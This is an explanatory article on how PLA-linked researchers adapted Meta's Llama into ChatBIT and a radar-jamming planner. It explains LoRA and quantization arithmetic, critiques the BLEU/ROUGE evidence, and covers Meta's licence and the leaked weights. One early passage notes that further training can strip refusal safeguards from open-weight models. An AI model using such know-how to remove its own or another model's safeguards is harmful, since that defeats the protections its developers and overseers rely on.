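# Military Use of Open-Weight Language Models by Chinese and American Defense Researchers

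## Open-weight models and how a military can adapt them

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool, on top of Llama, a language model that the American company Meta offers for download. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried the story as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). On the same day, Sunny Cheung (2024) described ChatBIT and several similar Chinese projects in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. On 4 November, Nick Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US defense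 and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir, could use Llama.

Researchers on both sides could work with Llama because Meta had released its weights. A language model is a program that writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), calls a model open-weight when anyone may download, use and change its weights. Companies usually call such models "open source", although few of them share the training data or the training code. With a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, the developer keeps the weights and customers send their questions to its servers.

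### Why a developer cannot take the weights back

The developer of a closed model can see users' queries, cut off a customer, or replace the model overnight. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't monitor or withdraw that copy, and releasing a safer version doesn't overwrite it. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) raised this problem in a June letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the first Llama. They wrote that developers can adapt a centralised model when people abuse it, whereas a model like Llama stays available to anyone once it is public. The senators granted that people had also misused ChatGPT for malware and fraud, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that they could not find in a closed one.

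Safeguards trained into an open-weight model offer limited protection because anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but further training can remove that behaviour as easily as it can add a new one. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI named this removal of safeguards as a security risk.

Nobody has a full count of open-model users. Meinhardt and colleagues note that people can run an open model on any sufficiently powerful computer, so no central source of data shows where the models have spread. Download figures are the usual substitute. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology puts worldwide downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). That figure counts transfers from public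 sites, but it doesn't include copies later passed between offices or show how anyone used the models.

The licence is the developer's remaining means of control, and a Reuters report published by Dawn noted that Meta has limited ways to enforce it on a public model. ChatBIT became known because its makers described it in an academic paper, and a team that published nothing would probably have gone unnoticed.

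### From a base model to a military tool

A team first picks a base model, the general model that it will specialise. A bigger model usually answers better but needs more hardware. The model's language also matters, and the first Llama was a poor fit for Chinese users. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Meta's researchers introduced the model, describes a training set made up mostly of web pages, the largest part of which had been filtered to remove everything that was not English. The Wikipedia portion covered 20 languages in Latin and Cyrillic scripts, but not Chinese. Cheung recounts that Chinese researchers complained about the shortage of Chinese in the training data and about how little the model knew of military matters. Many Chinese laboratories still started from Llama. By September 2025 the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba had overtaken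 Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, so a Chinese team choosing today has strong models in its own language.

Next the team gathers examples, typically questions paired with the answers it wants. Cheung says Chinese researchers have used military dialogue records, text from classified documents, live operational data and comments from military personnel. The footnote cites an article about smart policing in a security-industry magazine, which is weak evidence that anyone has trained Llama on classified military papers. A small set of examples can be enough. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) found that 9,000 well-chosen conversations made a better chatbot than 450,000 examples drawn from a larger, less suitable collection.

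The next step is fine-tuning, which is more training on this smaller set. The software gives the model a question, compares its answer with the wanted one, and shifts the weights slightly to make the wanted answer more likely. It repeats this over the whole set. Cheung reports that some Chinese work uses a variant called direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of good and bad answers so that it favours the good one.

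Fine-tuning an open-weight model takes relatively little computing power because the developer has already done the initial training, which takes far more. Touvron and colleagues estimate that the largest first-generation Llama, with 65 billion weights, took 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips about 21 days to train, or some 43,000 chip-days. Dettmers and colleagues turned that model into a chatbot in 24 hours on one chip. They scored it at 99.3% of ChatGPT's level on a popular set of test questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, but warned that such chatbot tests are not trustworthy.

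#### The LoRA arithmetic

Most of the saving in the fine-tuning step comes from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in every matrix. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ frozen and learns a correction to it, and it builds the correction by multiplying two thin matrices, B and A:

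W = W₀ + BA

The shared inner dimension of B and A is the rank, r. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task changes it in only a few independent directions, so a small r would be enough. B contains only zeros at the start of training, so the model behaves exactly as before. Training changes only B and A.

In the 13-billion-parameter Llama, the matrices in question have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, which makes 26,214,400 numbers, or about 26.2 million. At rank 8, B has 5,120 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,120 columns. Together they hold

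8 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 81,920

numbers, or 0.31% of the original matrix. The model has 40 layers. If a team adapts two such matrices in each layer, as Hu and colleagues did in one of their tests on the much larger GPT-3, it trains about 6.6 million numbers out of 13 billion, roughly 0.05%. Stored at two bytes each they fill a file of 13 megabytes, small enough to email.

Because adapters are small, one copy of the base model can serve several offices, each with its own adapter for work such as intelligence summaries or equipment manuals, and an operator can switch between them quickly. A team can also permanently add an adapter's product BA to the base weights W₀, and the resulting model runs no slower than the original.

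Whether LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning depends on how much the team wants to teach the model. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the four model families they tried. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, tested newer Llama and Qwen models. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. It also did noticeably worse when applied only to the attention matrices, as in the calculation above, and not to the other large matrices in each layer. Adapting all of them at rank 8 would still mean training only about 31 million numbers for the 13-billion-parameter Llama, equal to about a quarter of one percent of its parameters. A military that wants a model to learn its vocabulary and report style therefore loses little by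 using LoRA, but one that wants to teach it the contents of a whole library would probably lose more.

#### Compression and isolated networks

Computers normally store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 13 billion weights needs about 26 gigabytes of memory. Quantization, the usual form of compression, stores each weight less precisely. The software takes a block of weights, finds the largest in absolute size, and rescales the block so that every weight can be rounded to one of a fixed set of levels. With 8 bits and a block whose largest weight is 0.5, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.1 × 127 / 0.5 = 25.4, which rounds to 25 and comes back as 0.098 when the model runs. The error is small, and the file is half its original size. With 4 bits there are only 16 levels, and the same model shrinks to about 6.5 gigabytes.

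That figure is the minimum. Dettmers and colleagues list their own 4-bit chatbot of this size at 10 gigabytes. Part of the difference comes from the adapters, which stay at 16 bits, and from the scaling constant stored for each block. A good gaming card can hold a model of either size. Touvron and colleagues ran even the uncompressed model on a single V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017.

A team can also compress a model before fine-tuning it. QLoRA does this by freezing the weights in 4-bit form and training LoRA adapters on top. Ordinary fine-tuning of the 65-billion-parameter Llama takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory, or about 12 bytes per weight, because the computer must keep several working values for every weight it is changing. QLoRA reduced this to less than 48 gigabytes. At 12 bytes per weight, ordinary fine-tuning of the 13-billion-parameter version would need around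 156 gigabytes, the memory of several data-centre chips, so whether a small institute can do the work on a machine it already owns depends on the memory QLoRA saves.

The finished model needs no internet connection. An officer can carry it on a drive to an isolated network and run it there on secret material. American and Chinese agencies both want this. Clegg mentions that IBM supplies Llama to American national security agencies in data centres that the agencies manage. Cheung reports that PLA researchers also want light models for front-line equipment that cannot rely on a distant server. Compression lets a model run on hardware small enough for all these users.

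#### Looking documents up instead of retraining

Document retrieval (retrieval-augmented generation) does not change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages in a document collection that seem most relevant and gives them to the model with the question. The model then answers from those passages. An army can add the morning's reports to the collection by noon. It can also delete a document later, whereas removing a text from a model is very hard once the model has been trained on it.

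The weak point of retrieval is the search. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that if the search program finds the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. Even when the search works, retrieval does not always help. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared the two methods on US medical licensing questions, using open models of 4 billion weights, small enough for an institution to run on its own machines. The model with medical fine-tuning clearly beat the general model with a textbook-style collection to search, and adding the collection made no significant difference to either model. But medical exams test settled knowledge. A model's fixed weights go out of date on questions such as where a ship is this week or which unit has moved, and retrieval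 has an advantage there that such an exam would not show.

A model fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs may score better because it has learned new facts or because it has learned the expected form of an answer. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) makes this point about supervised fine-tuning in general. The point also applies to the Chinese papers, since a military chatbot that outscores its rivals on military questions could be benefiting from either.

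### How Llama became public

Meta first released Llama in four sizes under a licence for noncommercial research, according to *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023). Meta decided case by case whether to grant access to applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories.

The restriction lasted only days before a user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights by BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another with no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported the leak the following week, and Fortune (2023) described the debate over it on 8 March. Meta did not deny the leak. It sent takedown requests on copyright grounds, and at least one copy on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline. Such requests can remove copies from websites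 but not from private computers, and by then nobody knew how many private copies existed.

On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, including its weights, free for research and commercial use, subject to an acceptable use policy that lists forbidden purposes (Meta, 2023). Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version.

Reports on ChatBIT confused the two releases. Reuters wrote that the researchers had used "Llama 2 13B", and Cheung describes their base model as deriving from Llama 2. But Cheung also says the model was trained on one trillion tokens (word fragments) and cites the February 2023 paper, and both details match the first generation. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) also identified it as the original Llama. If that is right, ChatBIT's makers built on a model that Meta had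 never offered to the general public. Neither Reuters nor Cheung reports whether they applied for access or used a leaked copy.

### The Chinese institutions

The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) is the PLA's leading research body. Staff from two of its institutes, the Military Science Information Research Center and the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, co-wrote the ChatBIT paper. The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, is the PLA's university for science and engineering. Its researchers built the Tianhe supercomputers, and the US Commerce Department has restricted exports to the university since 2015.

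State-owned conglomerates with their own research institutes make most of China's weapons. The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) builds military aircraft, China North Industries Group (NORINCO) makes tanks, artillery and other land weapons, and China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) makes radars and communications equipment. Cheung found papers on language models by employees of all three.

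The ChatBIT paper also had authors from civilian universities, including Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. Beijing Institute of Technology is one of seven universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that have long worked for the arms industry. Western analysts call them the Seven Sons of National Defence. Minzu University mainly serves China's ethnic minorities and is not known for such work.

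The Chinese government wants mixed teams of this kind. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping raised to a national strategy in 2015, civilian and defense institutions share technology, staff and facilities. This makes it difficult for a developer like Meta to vet users, even before any leak. A university laboratory can apply for a model or download it for ordinary research, and a colleague with an AMS affiliation can join the project later. There are also many potential users. In a 2023 paper cited by Reuters, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general artificial intelligence.

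The same mixing makes the published papers harder to interpret. An AMS author on a paper is good evidence that military staff worked on the subject, but much weaker evidence that a military unit asked for the tool. Reuters could not establish that anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

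## ChatBIT: what the researchers built and what their test showed

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT in seven pages of the June 2024 issue of *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The researchers built the model for open-source intelligence, the work of gathering intelligence from public material such as news, journals and social media. (The term is unrelated to open-source software.) They write that demand for this work is growing, but that the language models researchers use hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent but false statements. They built ChatBIT to fix this problem, which they consider so severe that nobody can use the output directly for military intelligence.

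Three of the six authors, including the first, Zhang Huaping, work at Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials probably gave the model its name. Wei Shunping works at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong of the Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei of the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, are staff of AMS, the PLA's own research academy. The paper lists one grant, from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a civilian funder. With two AMS authors, ChatBIT wasn't a civilian project, but it looks more like the work of a university group with military colleagues than a tool that a PLA unit ordered.

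The team fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama, on about 100,000 dialogue records it had collected online. Cheung cites the paper in a passage about LoRA, so the researchers probably trained a small adapter and left the original weights unchanged.

ChatBIT probably learned few secrets, if any, because the records came from the internet. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the American security company Recorded Future, recounts that in November 2023 staff of the AMS information center complained that no language model existed for defense science and technology intelligence and that there was too little suitable text to train one. They also warned that state secrets are hard to use as training material. A team could avoid using secrets by training a specialized model on dialogues from the public web. Such a model might still be useful, but its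 military knowledge would come from sources that other people can read too.

### What BLEU and ROUGE count

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with one other model, Vicuna-13B. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities made Vicuna, a general chatbot, by fine-tuning the same Llama model on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT (LMSYS, *Vicuna*, 2023). ChatBIT scored higher on all four measures in the test of military knowledge.

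| Score | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Words and short phrases in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words of the reference answer that the model reproduces | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words that the model reproduces | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both answers have in the same order, with gaps allowed | 1.59 |

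Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information. These scores are poor evidence for that, because they measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer that the testers accepted as correct, not whether the answer's statements are true.

Suppose the reference answer to a question about a foreign laboratory is "the laboratory studies drones and networks", and a model answers "the laboratory builds drones and tanks". The answer is false, but it contains four of the six words in the reference (the, laboratory, drones, and):

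ROUGE-1 = 4/6 = 0.67

The reference has five pairs of neighbouring words. The false answer reproduces two of them, "the laboratory" and "drones and":

ROUGE-2 = 2/5 = 0.40

The four shared words appear in the same order in both sentences, so ROUGE-L is also 4/6. Another model might answer "its staff research unmanned aircraft and communications", which is true but shares only the word "and" with the reference. That answer would score 1/6 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and zero on ROUGE-2.

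BLEU divides the number of matches by the length of the model's answer instead of the length of the reference. On single words, the false answer gets 4/6 and the true one 1/7. The full score also counts matching phrases, usually of up to four words, across the whole set of questions, and is lower if the answers are too short.

Researchers designed these scores for other tasks. BLEU was a quick check on machine translation, where a good output should stay close to a professional translator's wording. Lin's *ROUGE* proposed a faster way to grade summaries, because grading by hand for a single conference would have taken more than 3,000 hours. In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, since each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.50,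 so the sentence that reverses who killed whom still gets half marks.

The weakness is serious in question answering, where one wrong word can make the whole answer wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) studied the problem using two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. ROUGE gave a fairly high score to "23 episodes" when the correct answer was "24 episodes", and it penalised long correct answers.

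One result in that study is directly relevant to ChatBIT. The researchers gave Mistral a set of real Google search questions twice, first with no examples and then with five sample questions and answers that showed the expected format. When they counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score passed a fixed threshold, the examples raised accuracy from 7.8% to 20.9%. When OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded the answers by meaning, accuracy fell from 39.0% to 35.8%. The two measures also moved in opposite directions on a second set of questions, though both rose on a third. Five examples could thus more than double a ROUGE-based result without making the answers more accurate. Fine-tuning on 100,000 dialogues gives a model far more opportunity to learn the expected format.

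ROUGE scores still track correctness to some degree. Across the three sets of questions, given one answer that GPT-4o mini marked right and one it marked wrong, ROUGE ranked the right one higher about 83% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. BLEU did so 62% to 68% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. ChatBIT's lead is therefore weak evidence that its answers were better.

The lead is also small. The ROUGE-1 lead of 3.21 points must be on a scale of 0 to 100, because a lead on a scale of 0 to 1 can't exceed 1. It therefore means roughly three more matching words for every hundred words in the reference answers. Zhang and colleagues give the leads to four decimal places in their abstract, but without the two models' scores or a margin of error. A reader can't tell from the abstract whether ChatBIT's answers were good or only slightly less poor than the other model's.

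### What the comparison with Vicuna leaves open

Even a real improvement over Vicuna might have little to do with military knowledge. If the questions were in Chinese, as seems likely, ChatBIT may only have been better at Chinese. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses a model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into word fragments, to estimate what text its developer used. Its estimate for the first Llama was 0.0% Chinese. Vicuna was also built on that model, and the ChatGPT conversations that LMSYS added were probably mostly in English. A team could probably have beaten Vicuna on a Chinese test by fine-tuning Llama on Chinese conversations with no military content.

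Vicuna was an easy model for a specialised Chinese chatbot to beat. To help show whether the military examples improved ChatBIT, the team could have fine-tuned the same Llama on 100,000 ordinary Chinese dialogues. If ChatBIT had beaten that model on military questions, the military examples would explain the difference. The team could also have tested a Chinese open model of about the same size to learn whether Llama was a sensible base, since several were available by late 2023.

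It is also unclear where the test questions came from. If the team held back part of its own collection for testing, as teams often do, ChatBIT had trained on many thousands of answers from the same websites, in the same style, while Vicuna had trained on few or none of them. The same dialogue often appears on several sites, so copies of some test questions could have been in the training data. Questions from a different source, or gathered after training, would have made the test fairer.

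Cheung describes two examples from the paper. When asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave a full and accurate account of the laboratory's work on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna's answer was wrong. The second question was about "combat power contribution rate and combat effectiveness correlation", which are measures for evaluating weapons. ChatBIT explained them in depth, while Vicuna's answer was superficial.

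These samples are more informative than the scores because somebody read the answers and checked whether they made sense. They suggest that ChatBIT had learned some military facts and vocabulary. But the researchers chose which samples to print, and two good answers can't show how often the model is wrong. The laboratory also describes its research on its public website, so an analyst could have found the same information with a search engine.

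Zhang and colleagues began with the problem of hallucination. A test of whether they had reduced it would have people who know the subject read a few hundred answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and count the false statements. The four scores don't measure how often a model makes false statements. A model could get closer to the reference wording on average and still invent a weapon's range in one answer out of ten.

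The test also left out most of what an intelligence analyst does. An analyst using public sources has to find the relevant reports, notice when they conflict, decide which to trust and say how certain the conclusion is. Much of the material is also new, whereas ChatBIT's answer about the Army Research Laboratory is the kind of information one would look up in an encyclopedia. Haver summarises an August 2024 article in PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, which compared large models to encyclopedias that can only draw on their training data and so cannot replace up-to-date intelligence.

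### Two errors in the press

Reuters wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed other models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as "ChatGPT-4". The 90% figure describes those other models, but it is easy to misread as describing ChatBIT. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes* mistakenly reported that ChatBIT itself had reached about 90% of GPT-4's capabilities. Fortune (2024) was more careful and noted that it wasn't clear what "capable" meant.

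The number comes from the post that launched Vicuna and describes that model. LMSYS chose eight categories, including roleplay, coding and mathematics, had GPT-4 generate questions for them, and picked ten from each. GPT-4 then scored the answers of two chatbots at a time, each out of ten. Vicuna's scores totaled 638 and ChatGPT's 693, so Vicuna reached 92% of ChatGPT's total. GPT-4 wrote the questions and graded the answers but was not the model Vicuna was compared with. The post's subtitle mentioned both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which may be how they became mixed up. Cheung cites the same post for the claim that Vicuna reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance.

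LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Vicuna's total was 704 when GPT-4 marked it beside Alpaca, a weaker chatbot, so its mark depended partly on its opponent. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, found that GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. GPT-4's clear preferences matched those of human experts about 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts matched one another. The method is therefore a reasonable rough guide to which general chatbot people prefer.

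ChatBIT beat Vicuna, and Vicuna scored about 90% as high as ChatGPT, but these results can't be combined to estimate how ChatBIT compares with ChatGPT. The first test measured word overlap on military questions, while the second used GPT-4's ratings of answers to general questions. Nobody has published a comparison of ChatBIT with ChatGPT or GPT-4.

The other error was confusing the first Llama with Llama 2. Reuters's early text dated "Llama 2 13B" to February 2023, the month the first Llama was released. On 2 November, The Japan Times (2024) printed a version that dropped the date but kept "Llama 2", leaving a sentence that broke off after "Meta". A later version in Pakistan Today has "an earlier Llama 13B" instead, which matches the abstract, where Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B.

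The correction makes ChatBIT look older and weaker than it did in the first reports, and it confirms that the base model was the restricted version that later leaked. But Reuters was right that a different Chinese paper, by employees of the aircraft maker AVIC, had used Llama 2.

### The dispute over ChatBIT's importance

In the Reuters text printed by Pakistan Today, Cheung said this was the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically studying open models, particularly Meta's, and trying to put them to military use. The ChatBIT paper supports this claim about what the PLA was trying to do. Two AMS researchers co-wrote the paper, a military university's journal published it, and it openly discusses military applications.

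In the Jamestown article, Cheung goes further, writing that the scores show ChatBIT's effectiveness in "accurately interpreting nuanced military contexts" and that Chinese adaptations of Llama are already improving the country's defense capabilities. The article calls BLEU and ROUGE military-relevant benchmarks, but they are general measures of wording that work the same way on any subject, so ChatBIT's test doesn't support a conclusion about military capability.

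Meta replied that the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. In a longer statement to Gizmodo, it added that Chinese firms were releasing open models as fast as American firms, or faster.

Meta was right that the model was old. The first Llama had been out for 16 months when the ChatBIT paper appeared, and by the time of the Reuters report Meta had released Llama 3.1, which it described as a rival to the best closed models. The model's age is a good reason not to worry much about ChatBIT itself, but it should not ease worries about the method, because a team that can fine-tune an old Llama can do the same with a new one. Papers also appear months after the work is done, so the model in a published experiment will usually be out of date.

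The availability of Chinese models is a better argument for Meta, because if the PLA could get equally good models at home, Llama added little to what it could already do. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar point without Meta's commercial interest in the outcome. In comments quoted by Mobile World Live, Miller called ChatBIT "a simple Q and A bot" and saw nothing in the paper to suggest it would be very useful to a military, especially next to newer Chinese models that were better than Llama-13B. The published test gives little reason to disagree with Miller's assessment.

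Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned what the ChatBIT team had achieved with only 100,000 dialogue records. She told Reuters that this was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

The researchers used the 100,000 records to fine-tune Llama-13B, which Meta had already pretrained, or initially trained, on about one trillion tokens. Fine-tuning normally uses far less data than pretraining, so the fair comparison is with other fine-tuned models, not with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

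Vicuna, the obvious comparison, was trained on a similar number of conversations to ChatBIT. LMSYS used about 70,000 for the first version. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes a later version trained on 125,000 conversations, or 370 million tokens. That is less than 0.04% of a trillion, so by Pineau's measure Vicuna's training data was also a drop in the ocean. Dettmers and colleagues trained a chatbot on even fewer conversations, 9,000.

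ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogue records could have held roughly 8.5 million to 300 million tokens, depending on their length. The lower figure assumes each record was one question with a short answer, like Alpaca's 52,000 training examples, which averaged about 85 tokens. The higher figure assumes longer conversations like Vicuna's, which averaged almost 3,000 tokens. Either amount is normal for fine-tuning.

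Pineau's doubt about ChatBIT's capabilities is still reasonable, although the number of records is a weak argument for it. ChatBIT's general ability came from Llama-13B, and fine-tuning of this size would not have made the model much more capable. The fine-tuning could teach it some terms, some facts and the expected style of answer, which is roughly what the two samples show.

ChatBIT may have been cheap to build. LMSYS spent around $300 on computing to train Vicuna-13B, using eight A100 chips for one day, while the base model had taken about 135,000 chip-hours to train. If ChatBIT cost about as much as Vicuna, a university laboratory could have paid for it out of an ordinary grant. The project is evidence that military researchers were interested, but an experiment this cheap is weak evidence of what the PLA considers important.

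### Whether anyone uses ChatBIT

There is no public evidence that any military unit has used ChatBIT. Reuters reported that the researchers had not said whether the model was in service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities or computing power. China's Defence Ministry, the researchers and their institutions did not reply to questions from Reuters. A Pentagon spokesman said that open-source models had benefits and drawbacks, and that the department would keep monitoring competitors' capabilities.

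According to Cheung, the researchers argue that ChatBIT's performance shows it is ready for military question answering, situational analysis and operational support. But in the passage that Reuters quoted, they say that ChatBIT will serve intelligence analysis after "technological refinement", and that they will explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. These statements are consistent with a research prototype that its makers hope someone will adopt.

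Haver looked at a wider range of evidence in June 2025, including patents and procurement records, and concluded that it was still unclear how far the PLA would adopt generative AI for intelligence work. The study discusses ChatBIT under academic research. Haver did not try to verify Chinese technical claims, and warned that people who develop or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well the tools work.

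Other AMS researchers were cautious at the time. In the same issue of *National Defense Technology* as the ChatBIT paper, Wu, Guo and Hou (2024), who work at the same AMS information center as Geng, examined how models that handle sound and images as well as text might help with research on public audio and video. They judged that such models still fell short of direct practical use. According to Haver, researchers from that center had warned in February 2024 that building ChatGPT-like systems into military command and control could have catastrophic consequences because of the systems' limits.

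A PLA office may still have tried ChatBIT secretly, since the PLA has no reason to announce what its analysts use. If so, it probably didn't keep the model for long. Haver judges that the PLA very likely adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, and those were far more capable than anything a team could make from the first Llama.

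## Chinese experiments with Llama in radar jamming, battle simulation and policing

ChatBIT was one of several Chinese projects that Cheung described in November 2024. Engineers at the aircraft maker AVIC had used Llama 2 to plan radar jamming in a simulated air battle. Staff at the arms maker NORINCO wanted to use it to direct simulated troops, and researchers were studying how police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, might use it. Cheung described the models as "deployed" in the heading for the jamming and police work, but the text under it describes a simulation and a study in progress. Of the three projects, only the jamming study has a test result.

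### Jamming in a simulated air fight

A fighter's radar finds a target by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. The target can defend itself with a jammer, a transmitter that hides the echoes in noise or sends false ones that make nonexistent aircraft appear on the enemy's screen. A person or program has to choose which frequencies to jam, how strongly and when. A bad choice wastes power on a frequency the radar has already left, and every transmission can help the enemy locate the jammer.

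Peng Haojie and three co-authors published a study of radar jamming in the *Journal of Detection & Control* in October 2024. According to Cheung, they used Llama 2 at the strategic level to choose the settings for disrupting the enemy's radar, and a reinforcement-learning agent at the tactical level to adjust the jamming from moment to moment as the opponent manoeuvred.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step of the simulation, it receives readings, such as the distance to the enemy, and picks an action. The software then gives it a reward, a number calculated with the researchers' formula. Over many simulated fights, training shifts the agent towards actions that brought higher rewards. The agent starts with no information about radar and may take pointless actions for thousands of fights. A language model has been trained on text about radar and can suggest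 a sensible plan from the start, which is probably why the team combined the two.

The division also suits the speed of each program. A computer running a language model must read all the model's weights from memory for each word fragment it writes. The smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia A100 chip reads up to about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most about 140 fragments a second in a single answer, or 14 in a tenth of a second. A computer small enough for an aircraft would probably be slower. Reinforcement-learning agents are usually much smaller and can choose an action within milliseconds.

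#### What the reward score means

Cheung reports that the combination raised reward scores by about 25 to 31%, and takes this to mean more successful jamming and fewer ineffective actions. How much safer a pilot would be depends on the formula behind the score. Suppose a formula gives one point for every second in which the enemy radar loses the aircraft, and takes away half a point for every useless transmission. An agent that hides the aircraft for 50 seconds and makes 20 useless transmissions scores

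50 − 0.5 × 20 = 40

If Llama's advice removes only the useless transmissions, the score rises from 40 to 50, a 25% gain, even though the radar loses the aircraft for no longer than before. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If finishing the fight earned a 100-point bonus, the same improvement would raise the score from 140 to 150, a gain of about 7%.

The result is still evidence that Llama helped with the task as the researchers had defined it, but it doesn't mean that 25 to 31% more aircraft would survive or that the jammer would work against a real radar. A simulated radar behaves as programmed, and an agent can learn to exploit quirks that no real radar has. *Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs via Expert Knowledge* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable drone simulation, built at Beihang University, in which a language model planned the opponent's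 flight paths. These paths often earned the opponent more reward than fixed paths did. Yang, Zhang and colleagues make no claim about jamming outside the simulator, and the same limit applies to the AVIC result.

#### Stronger claims in the press

The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* gives more detail about what appears to be the same study, based on a report in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. It names the developers as Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, the AVIC institute that designed the J-20 stealth fighter. The system reportedly beat skilled human operators and changed its attack strategy up to ten times a second. Its training data reportedly included classified combat logs and weapons inventories. That claim has passed through two news outlets, but if it is true, the team used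 much more sensitive data than ChatBIT's makers, who used dialogues from the internet.

The two accounts also differ on what the language model did. In The Decoder's version, the reinforcement-learning part processes the sensor readings first, the software turns them into words, and the language model makes the decisions that become commands to the jammer. At ten decisions a second, the smallest Llama 2 could produce only about 14 word fragments per decision, even on an A100. Cheung's version, in which Llama sets the plan and a faster program carries it out, is more plausible. Llama may not need to be on the aircraft. The paper's title, in Cheung's translation, refers to optimizing the "training" of a jamming strategy, and a language model could help train an agent on the ground, which would later fly without the language model.

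The comparison with human operators is hard to interpret without knowing what the humans had to do. EurAsian Times' *China’s J-20 Mighty Dragon’s Designer Unveils “ChatGPT Military”* reports that the system makes up to ten decisions a second and a person makes one or two, so a program might win a simulated contest on speed alone. The same article calls the project the first public case of language models "directly integrated into weapons systems", but also reports that the team considers the research experimental. The Decoder also describes it as being in the testing phase, and neither outlet mentions a flight test.

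In a June 2026 paper, Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at the same Chengdu institute, warned that language models invent aircraft specifications and get radar frequency bands wrong, according to *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026), a post on the aviation blog MiGFlug that summarizes another South China Morning Post story. Zhang was discussing intelligence analysis, but getting the band wrong would also be serious in jamming, because a jammer has little effect on a radar that works in a different band.

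### Simulated troops and police reports

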